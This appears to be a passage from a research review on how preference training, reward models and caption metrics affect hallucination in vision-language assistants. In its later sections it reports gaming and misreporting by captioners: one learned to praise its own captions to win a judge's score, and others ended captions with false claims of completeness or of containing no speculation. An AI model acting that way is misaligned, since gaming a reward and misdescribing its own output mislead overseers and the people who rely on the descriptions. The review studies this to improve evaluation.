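For the last row, Yu and colleagues trained RLHF-V to imitate 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger assistant. RLHF-V then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and twice as many of its answers included an object that was not in the image. They conclude that it had learned to supply more detail than it could see. Pressure towards detail can therefore cause hallucination even when the training signal includes no human preferences, as in this imitation step.

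RLHF-V may have improved partly by describing less. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as RLHF-V, but about the same share of each model's mentions were false. Compared with Muffin, RLHF-V scored lower on a test of detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) but higher on informativeness in MMHal-Bench (40.0 against 33.4). Neither test measures how many of an image's objects a description covers.

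Yu and colleagues also measured how much more often an assistant invents a scene's usual objects, such as a person in a street, when describing that scene. Averaged over four kinds of scene, the rate rose by 1.7 percentage points for RLHF-V and 9.2 for LLaVA-1.5. They take the smaller rise as a sign that RLHF-V has learned the limits of reasonable generalisation. The corrections made false objects rarer in all settings, but the familiar scene still raised the rate by about the same proportion, a little over 40% for both models.

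To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues replaced their data with 2,200 comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. They found that 200 corrected answers reduced hallucination about as much as ten times as many rankings. Part of this advantage may come from the answers themselves, because the corrections fixed Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings compared answers by LLaVA.

### Reward models that hardly use the image

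A reward model can predict most human choices without the image if accurate and inaccurate answers are worded differently. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three image preference datasets. They trained reward models with and without the images, then measured how often each picked the preferred answer, which guessing would do half the time.

| When the reward model has the image | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
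|---|---|---|---|
| In training and testing | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| In training only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Never | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A text-only network identified the corrected answer in 85.5% of RLHF-V's pairs. Length was one clue, since the corrected answer was longer in 67.8% of pairs. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths, accuracy fell only slightly, so the text must contain other clues. Yu and colleagues had expected corrections to keep such shallow patterns out of RLHF-V's data. POVID introduced a similar pattern by adding hallucinations to correct answers to produce the rejected ones. These additions often included description that the question hadn't asked for, so reward models learned to penalize irrelevant description instead of checking it against the image.

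These clues are unreliable on other data. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on new pairs from the collection used in training and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Li and colleagues then divided the unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only reward model got them right. The reward model with the image was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Giving more weight in training to pairs that can't be judged from the text alone raised average accuracy on unfamiliar collections from 68.1% to 78.5%.

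*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links the same over-reliance on language to models giving too much weight to how informative an answer is when they act as judges. Like a careless rater, such a judge would choose the answer with the cup of tea because it seems more informative.

Benchmarks for reward models measure how often a model chooses the better of two answers. On *VL-RewardBench* (2024), GPT-4o chose correctly 65.4% of the time, and models failed mainly at basic perception rather than reasoning. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) found that the best models reached 72% accuracy on 5,211 expert-labelled comparisons.

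Judges' scores on hallucination alone vary widely. In the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports 34.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 50.5% for a reward model called MM-RLHF-Reward and 67.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini's score is so far below 50% that it suggests some feature of the false answers led the model to favor them. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) reports 80.0% for its own reward model, the highest of those it compares, and 65.3% for a rival, IXC-2.5-Reward. But on general questions, Skywork scores 66.0% and IXC 80.3%. A reward model can therefore be good at picking the generally better answer and mediocre at detecting false content. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the newest models.

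An accuracy of 80% may also be less adequate for training than it appears. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model misjudges. A reward model that overlooks mentions of objects not in the image has the same effect as a human rater who overlooks them, and over thousands of attempts the assistant can learn which of these errors go unpenalised.

Penalising length, the obvious remedy, has shown drawbacks in studies of text-only models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models trained on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers. Some had acquired the opposite bias and preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods of removing the length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people want a longer answer.

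### Raters or reward models

None of these studies isolates rater preference as the cause of hallucination after preference training. LLaVA-RLHF's workers were told to put accuracy first, and RLHF-V's annotators corrected errors. Neither dataset records which answers casual raters prefer overall, so neither can show what an assistant would learn from those raters' preferences.

Sun and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of RLHF is the best evidence for reward-model error. Both used the same human choices, and the MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.8 to 2.1 when the reward model also had text about the image. This suggests that the raters' choices weren't the whole problem. But penalties for length and wrong answers were added at the same time, and either could explain the gain.

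*Reward Bias Substitution* notes that people disproportionately chose longer answers in preference datasets, and that length strongly influences votes in large crowdsourced comparisons. This evidence comes from text, and longer answers are often better, so it doesn't show that people prefer false detail about a picture.

An experiment could test whether hallucination comes from the raters or from the reward model and training method. Researchers would collect two sets of choices for the same pairs of answers, one from casual raters giving an overall preference and one from trained checkers counting errors. They would then train the same kind of reward model and assistant on each set. Any difference in how many objects the two assistants invent would come from the raters, while any increase in hallucination that remained with the checkers' choices would point to the reward model or the training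 method.

Nam and Jeong's own method, which uses no human raters, suggests that choices between whole answers can work if the judge looks only for accuracy. The assistant describes a photograph several times, and an image generator draws a picture from each description. A large vision-language model notes which objects appear in both the drawings and the photograph. The assistant uses these notes to write new answers, and the large model picks the ones that fit the photograph best and worst. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs with DPO cut the share of its answers with an invented object from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench. But the main comparison doesn't include coverage, so some of this drop could come from shorter or vaguer descriptions.

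### Rewarding parts of an answer

More detailed feedback doesn't automatically solve the coverage problem. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,386 pairs from a dataset that labels individual errors and their severity. Standard DPO lowered CHAIRs on Object HalBench from 53.0% to 37.7%. Versions that took severity into account ranged from 36.0% to 40.3%, so the extra information brought no clear benefit. On AMBER, all the trained versions hallucinated less than the original but covered slightly less of the image, with coverage falling from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4%. Alqahtani and colleagues used one base model and didn't repeat the runs, so small differences between versions mean little.

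*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) attributes the loss of coverage to rewards that apply to a whole answer. If answer A gets a low reward because of its cup, training also makes the correct sentence about the clock less probable. An assistant can avoid this risk by naming fewer objects. When Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, the group-comparison method that Liang proposed for captioners, the number of separate facts per detailed description fell from 41.6 to 31.7. With a variant called DAPO, it fell to 24.3.

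Their alternative, SCAPO, divides an answer into short segments and rewards each one separately:

- A segment with any invented object gets a penalty, whatever else it contains.
- A segment that names only real objects gets a reward, which is larger for objects the answer hasn't mentioned before.
- A segment that names no object gets a small penalty, to discourage filler.

Answer A would get a reward for the clock and an independent penalty for the cup. It would get nothing for the real coffee table mentioned in the same sentence as the cup.

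The rewards come from object labels rather than human preferences. A vision-language model labelled 5,000 COCO photographs for the presence or absence of 160 object types. Long and colleagues checked 30 random labels for each type and revised the labelling until a sample had no errors. This test is fairly lenient, since a type with 5% wrong labels would pass about one time in five. The table compares rewards from these labels with rewards from COCO's own labels, which cover fewer of the objects the assistant mentions.

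| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | COCO: false mentions | COCO: coverage | AMBER: false mentions | AMBER: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SCAPO | 15.1% | 64.3% | 4.9% | 64.0% |
| Rewards from COCO labels | 13.9% | 78.8% | 4.6% | 66.1% |
| Rewards from the new labels | 13.4% | 73.7% | 4.8% | 73.2% |

Scores in the COCO columns use COCO's original labels. Coverage rose on both benchmarks, while the share of false mentions fell a little. With the COCO labels as the reward, most of the extra coverage didn't carry over to AMBER, presumably because the assistant had received no reward for mentioning real objects outside COCO's list.

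Long and colleagues also tried a reward for the whole answer that combined accuracy and coverage. Coverage rose, but so did the share of false mentions, to 17%. Nguyen and colleagues' similar reward for InstructBLIP reduced hallucination with hardly any loss of coverage. Segment-level rewards may therefore not be the only way to stop an assistant from saying less.

SCAPO mostly improves coverage, which matters to people who rely on the descriptions. On AMBER, the assistant named about 14% more of the real objects, and the share of its mentions that were false stayed almost the same. If it repeated itself as often as before, each description would contain roughly 12% more invented objects.

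## Scoring the long captions that assistants write

A COCO reference caption has about ten words, while an assistant's description of the same photograph may have several hundred. CIDEr and CLIPScore both become unreliable at that length, and their scores move in opposite directions. Researchers now often use language models as judges instead, either to choose the better of two captions or to check one caption claim by claim. Some also train captioners on these judgments.

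### CIDEr collapses while CLIPScore rises

Sarto and colleagues had assistants describe COCO's test images twice, first briefly and then using each assistant's default prompt, such as "What is the content of the image?" The table shows the results for three assistants and people.

| Captions | Average words | CIDEr | METEOR | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, short | 14.5 | 69.6 | 28.0 | 0.785 |
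| LLaVA-1.5, long | 49.5 | 0.3 | 23.0 | 0.813 |
| InstructBLIP, short | 10.2 | 142.2 | 31.8 | 0.786 |
| InstructBLIP, long | 43.3 | 2.8 | 25.0 | 0.828 |
| IDEFICS-3, short | 14.2 | 62.2 | 24.5 | 0.801 |
| IDEFICS-3, long | 123.6 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 0.777 |
| People | 10.4 | 87.6 | 24.1 | 0.782 |

CIDEr falls mostly because the captions are longer. With a ten-word reference, CIDEr-D's length penalty multiplies the similarity by 0.25 for a 20-word caption and by 0.004 for a 30-word one. At the average length of LLaVA-1.5's long captions, the factor is below one billionth. A perfect 50-word description and a completely invented one would both score practically zero.

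IDEFICS-3's long captions get a higher CIDEr score than LLaVA-1.5's, although they are more than twice as long on average, presumably because some of them were short enough to earn credit. CIDEr no longer rewards plausible guesses in captions this long, but it doesn't reward accuracy either.

CLIPScore works differently. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a single vector. Training on images and captions from the web brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. The score is

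CLIPScore = 2.5 × cosine of the image's vector and the caption's vector

with negative values set to zero. LLaVA-1.5's rise from 0.785 to 0.813 therefore corresponds to a rise in the average cosine from 0.314 to 0.325.

CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), which is fewer than 60 ordinary English words, and the usual CLIPScore program cuts off the rest. Most of LLaVA-1.5's long captions probably fit, but about half of a typical long caption from IDEFICS-3 is cut off. An object invented in the missing text can't affect the score.

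Sarto and colleagues conclude that metrics like CLIPScore remain largely reliable for long captions, but their comparison doesn't establish this, because they didn't count hallucinations in these captions or ask people to judge them. In the tests described earlier, InstructBLIP named an absent object in at most 6.5% of its short captions and about 60% of its detailed ones, yet in this comparison its long captions get a higher CLIPScore than its short ones. The two sets of captions came from different experiments, but a higher CLIPScore is still weak evidence that a longer caption is accurate.

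### False details that raise the score

A more direct test is to add one false detail to a true text and see whether the score falls. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) did this with CLIP in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*. They took a short phrase from a human caption, such as "a log", and used a language model to write a plausible but false addition, such as "and zebras". Other additions misstated how something related to the first object, such as saying that elephants were walking away from the log when they were near it. They checked the comparisons against the images by hand and discarded any addition that was true or ambiguous.

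On COCO images, CLIP scored the true phrase higher than the one with a false addition in only 34.0% of 509 comparisons, while guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right in 40.2% of comparisons when the addition was a wrong object or description, and in 27.8% when it was a wrong relation. Its success rate was also well below half when a different language model wrote the false additions (28.6%) and when the images came from CC3M, a web collection (36.1%).

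This looks very different from CLIPScore's 87.2% success rate on FOIL, probably for the same reason as with CIDEr. FOIL replaces a correct word, while this test only adds a false one.

Kargi and colleagues attribute the weakness to CLIP's training, which compares whole captions with whole images. CLIP can usually pick out the right caption from a batch of unrelated ones by recognising the main subject, so the training rarely requires it to check each detail.

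Part of the effect may come from the very short starting phrases. Few web captions consist only of "a log", so CLIP may score almost any longer text higher, true or false. This hardly matters for ranking captioners, because an invented detail raises the score whatever the cause. But the experiment used short texts, and the effect could be smaller when a false sentence is added to a description that already has ten true ones.

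CLIP does better after training on the parts of captions. Kargi and colleagues split each training caption into objects and relations, and trained CLIP to score each part above a slightly altered false version, such as "white horse" in place of "brown horse". Their model, CS-CLIP, scored the true phrase higher in 76.4% of the first set of COCO comparisons and 66.2% of the CC3M comparisons.

A model could also do well on this test by favouring short texts. Kargi and colleagues therefore checked how often adding a true detail to a phrase raised its score and adding a false one lowered it. CS-CLIP got both right 58.2% of the time on COCO, compared with about 17% for random ordering. This is a clear improvement, but CS-CLIP is still a poor safeguard against hallucination, because it scores the phrase with a false detail above the original in a quarter to a third of cases.

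### CapArena's votes on detailed captions

Between October 2024 and February 2025, Cheng, Song and colleagues collected 6,522 human votes for *CapArena* (2025) to find out which metrics agree with people on long captions. Each vote compared two detailed descriptions of the same photograph, drawn from those written by 14 assistants and by people. The photographs came from DOCCI, a collection with long, carefully written human descriptions.

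The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors, and spent an average of 142 seconds on each pair. They had first tried scoring single captions from 1 to 5, but most captions covered the main content and the annotators couldn't agree on exact grades. For the votes, they followed guidelines that favored precision and informativeness and heavily penalized mentions of objects clearly absent from the image. The guidelines also stated that longer captions aren't inherently better. In one example, a caption lost because it included speculation, based on some parked cars, that a dealership had a large inventory.

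The annotators rated carefully, but they gave overall preferences and didn't mark individual errors. A caption with an invented object could therefore win by describing the rest of the scene better.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often each metric matched the annotator's verdict on a pair, with ties allowed, and how closely its ranking of the captioners matched the human ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. The easiest pairs in the table are those in which one captioner is much better than the other.

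| Judge | Same verdict, all pairs | Same verdict, easiest pairs | Match with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second annotator | 68.3% | 81.0% | not applicable |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 67.2% | 0.71 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | 26.6% | −0.57 |
| LongCLIPScore | 40.0% | 42.2% | −0.23 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | 37.8% | −0.28 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 44.1% | 0.28 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 47.7% | 0.42 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 65.7% | 0.79 |
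| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 68.7% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 74.0% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with a human description | 62.7% | 73.3% | 0.94 |

CLIPScore tended to rank the better captioners lower, the opposite of what Sarto and colleagues expected. It agreed with the annotators least on the easiest pairs, which would not happen if its errors were random. The token limit may be partly responsible, since it cuts off much of a long caption. But LongCLIPScore, a variant for longer text, also correlates negatively with the human ranking, so the limit can't be the only cause.

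METEOR does well for such an old metric, but simply choosing the longer caption agrees with the votes slightly more often. METEOR mostly weights recall, and a longer caption usually reproduces more of a long reference. METEOR ranks the captioners better than length does, but the difference is uncertain with so few captioners.

VDC-Score turns the human description into questions and answers, and a language model checks whether the caption gives the same answers. It does about as well as METEOR on individual pairs but ranks captioners better, presumably because its errors are less biased toward particular captioners.

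Every metric in the study was biased towards some captioners. Cheng and colleagues measured this bias by comparing each captioner's win rate under a metric with its win rate in the human votes. The average gap was 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for GPT-4o, and the rule of always picking the longer caption was especially biased. GPT-4o also scored its own captions, and its small average gap doesn't rule out a bias towards them.

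The study also produced an automatic test, CapArena-Auto. GPT-4o compares a new captioner's descriptions of 600 images with those of three existing assistants, using a human description of each image as a reference. The captioner gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. A run costs $4, and the resulting ranking has a 0.94 correlation with the human ranking.

That figure measures only agreement about which captions are better, and GPT-4o and the annotators may agree while both overlooking false content. GPT-4o answered about a third of VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions incorrectly.

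The annotators rated the best assistants, including GPT-4o, as good as or better than the people who wrote DOCCI's descriptions. Cheng and colleagues found that the people sometimes missed details that GPT-4o included, so coverage may explain much of its success. GPT-4o still made errors that seem to come from a language prior. For a photograph of a car with its rear lifted off the road, it wrote that the front was in the air, which is more common.

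### Checking one claim at a time

A verdict on a whole caption doesn't show which parts are false. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, describe a more detailed method:

1. A language model splits a long human description into separate claims, such as "The book is blue".
2. A second language model reads the machine caption and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or missing, quoting the relevant words.
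3. A program finds the sentence that contains each quotation. A sentence counts as supported if it supports at least one claim, as contradicted if it only contradicts claims, and as generic if it does neither.

The judge isn't given the photograph, and it checks the human description's claims against the caption, not the caption's claims against the image, so it can easily miss details that the caption adds. Suppose the description of the girl on the couch mentions her, the couch, the dog and the blue book, and an assistant writes: "A girl is reading a red book on a couch. A cup of tea stands beside her. The room feels calm."

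The first sentence counts as supported because it mentions the girl and the couch, although the book is the wrong colour. The second counts as generic because no claim concerns a cup, so it gets the same label as the harmless remark about the room. By this measure, the caption contains no contradicted sentences. (The wrong colour does count when the program scores claims instead of sentences.)

The judges are accurate at the narrower task of comparing a claim with a caption. The paper's authors also labelled 347 of the judgements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Qwen3-8B agreed with the human labels at 0.89 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.92, while two people agreed with each other at 0.94. All the judges did worst on contradictions.

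Volunteers then compared some of the verdicts with the photographs. Of 150 sentences labelled as contradicted, 139 did conflict with the image, three were correct and the human description was wrong, and eight were ambiguous. The volunteers also confirmed 142 of 150 claims labelled as supported, which came from a captioner called PAGER.

The number of errors it misses is less certain. For each of two captioners, the volunteers also checked about 100 generic sentences from the last quarter of captions. They found that 4% of one captioner's sentences and 5% of the other's were visibly wrong. This suggests that few generic sentences near the end contain invented details. But most new detail comes earlier, and the volunteers didn't check whether sentences labelled as supported also contained something false.

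Hu and colleagues used the method to locate errors in six assistants' descriptions of 198 images. Contradictions were about ten percentage points more common in the middle half of a caption than in its first quarter. Three of the six assistants made fewer contradictions in the last quarter than in the first, while the share of generic content rose from 10% to 28% on average. Assistants seem to make most errors where they add small details, and then often finish with remarks about the atmosphere. The human descriptions showed neither pattern, which is unsurprising because their claims came from the same descriptions.

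### RubiCap's tailored criteria

*RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to supply the reward for training a captioner. Five assistants describe a training image, and another model compares their descriptions with the captioner's. This model treats a detail as true if at least three of the five mention it, then writes pass-or-fail criteria for whatever the captioner got wrong or left out. For a photograph of a cake, one criterion requires the caption to give the inscription, "24 CARROT CAKE". Serious failures, such as an invented main object, count three times as much as minor ones. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a new caption passes.

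Under a criterion like the one for the cake's inscription, a caption fails whether it misreads the text or leaves it out. A wrong guess scores no lower than saying nothing, so by the earlier calculation any guess that might be right raises the expected score. A criterion can also forbid a false statement, but the system writes its criteria only once, before training, so they cover errors in the captioner's first description but not those it picks up later.

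The judge that applies the criteria during training is a small language model that can't see the image. It is instructed to fail a caption that hallucinates details not found in the criterion, but without the image it can't tell hallucinated details from true ones that the criterion leaves out.

Despite this weakness, the trained captioner did well with other judges. GPT-4.1, following instructions based on CapArena's, compared captions for images from PixMoCap, a collection with expert descriptions. It preferred the 7-billion-parameter version's captions to those of its untrained counterpart in 70.8% of comparisons and to the experts' descriptions in 67.4%.

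Huang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rate captions for accuracy, completeness, clarity and hallucination while looking at the image. RubiCap got the best ratings for accuracy and hallucination, ahead of much larger assistants. It also came first overall when GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the captions the same way, and experts in a human study preferred it to the other captioners. The hallucination rating is encouraging, but it is a model's judgment on a scale from 0 to 10, so it doesn't show how many invented objects the captions contained.

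In the same study, the researchers trained other captioners using a single overall score as the reward. A judge compared each caption with a reference and scored it from 0 to 10. At 7 billion parameters this worked nearly as well as RubiCap, with a win rate of 67.2% over the untrained version. At 3 billion, the win rate was only 7.8%, because the captioner had learned to praise its own captions instead of describing the picture, with sentences such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." This collapse didn't happen when the judge scored captions without a reference, so an overall score doesn't always fail, but a captioner can exploit it without saying anything about the image.

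Text overlap was still somewhat useful as a reward. Training on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a caption shares with its reference, gave the 7-billion-parameter captioner a win rate of 59.6%. But on another collection, DenseFusion, the same reward made a 2-billion-parameter captioner worse, with a win rate of 40.8%.

A related method, CapRL, rewards a caption if a language model can answer multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. Huang and colleagues point out that this can't penalise errors that no question covers. CapRL's captions also sometimes ended with a statement that they contained enough information to answer any question.

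### What PAGER's votes measured

Hu and colleagues turned their claim-by-claim method into a reward for PAGER, which they trained from a 4-billion-parameter version of the assistant Qwen3-VL. A caption gains 1 point for each supported claim and loses 0.5 for each contradicted one, while a missing claim scores zero. Claims about visual details carry more weight than claims that an object is present. The reward also adds 0.3 points for a supported detail or relation in the middle half of the caption, and it penalizes generic sentences in the last quarter and excessive length.

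These values set a low threshold for guessing. For a statement that the human description will either support or contradict, G is 1 and C is 0.5, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above one in three. For a detail in the middle of the caption, where G is 1.3, the threshold is 28%. An invented detail that the description doesn't address isn't penalized as a contradiction. In the last quarter of the caption, it can also avoid the penalty for generic text, because the judge there checks only whether a sentence contains something concrete.

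Training nevertheless reduced the share of sentences that contradicted the human descriptions. The table gives unweighted shares on the 198 test images. The first two rows follow from the differences between quarters that Hu and colleagues report.

| Share of sentences | Before training | PAGER |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted, first quarter | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| Contradicted, middle half | 42.2% | 35.4% |
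| Contradicted, last quarter | 29.8% | 23.5% |
| Supported, last quarter | 29.0% | 43.6% |
| Generic, last quarter | 41.2% | 32.9% |

Over the whole caption, the share of contradicted sentences fell from about 37% to 32%, but the captions became much longer. Their average length grew from 257 to 412 tokens on IIW-400 and from 229 to 423 on DOCCI, the two collections in the test. If PAGER's sentences are about as long as before, the average caption now contains roughly 40% to 60% more contradicted sentences.

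The extra length didn't always add information. On IIW-400, facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.46 to 3.43, which works out to about 14 facts per caption both before and after training. On DOCCI, facts per caption rose from about 12 to 14. A model judge still strongly preferred the longer captions, choosing PAGER's over the untrained version's 133 to 6 on IIW-400, excluding ties.

PAGER also won a human vote, but against different captioners. Five volunteers each ranked three captions for each of 100 images, one from PAGER, one from CapRL and one from an assistant trained to imitate human descriptions. PAGER received 389 of the 500 first-place votes (77.8%), CapRL 91 and the imitation-trained assistant 20. The vote didn't include the version of PAGER before training, so we can't tell from it whether people prefer 412-token captions to 257-token ones.

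CapRL's captions were longer than PAGER's on both test collections, at 475 tokens on IIW-400, so length alone doesn't explain the result. In their written reasons, the volunteers praised PAGER's fuller coverage and smoother transitions. They criticised CapRL for reading like a list and the imitation-trained assistant for omissions. The summary of these reasons includes nothing about false content, and the volunteers didn't rate accuracy separately. The volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the authors, though they didn't know which system had written each caption.

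One printed example shows why a separate count would help. The photograph shows an arcade racing game, and the human description mentions a kangaroo and two cars in the artwork above the screen. The untrained assistant added a dragon, which Hu and colleagues mark as a hallucination. PAGER left out the kangaroo and described "cartoonish dinosaurs". Its caption ends with the claim that it contains "No speculative details about functionality beyond what is visibly labeled".

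Another experiment in the same paper shows how a reward for detail can increase false content. Hu and colleagues replaced the separate rewards for the middle and end of the caption with a single reward that grew towards the end. The generic share of the last quarter fell from 32.9% to 30.7%, but the contradicted share rose from 23.5% to 29.1%.
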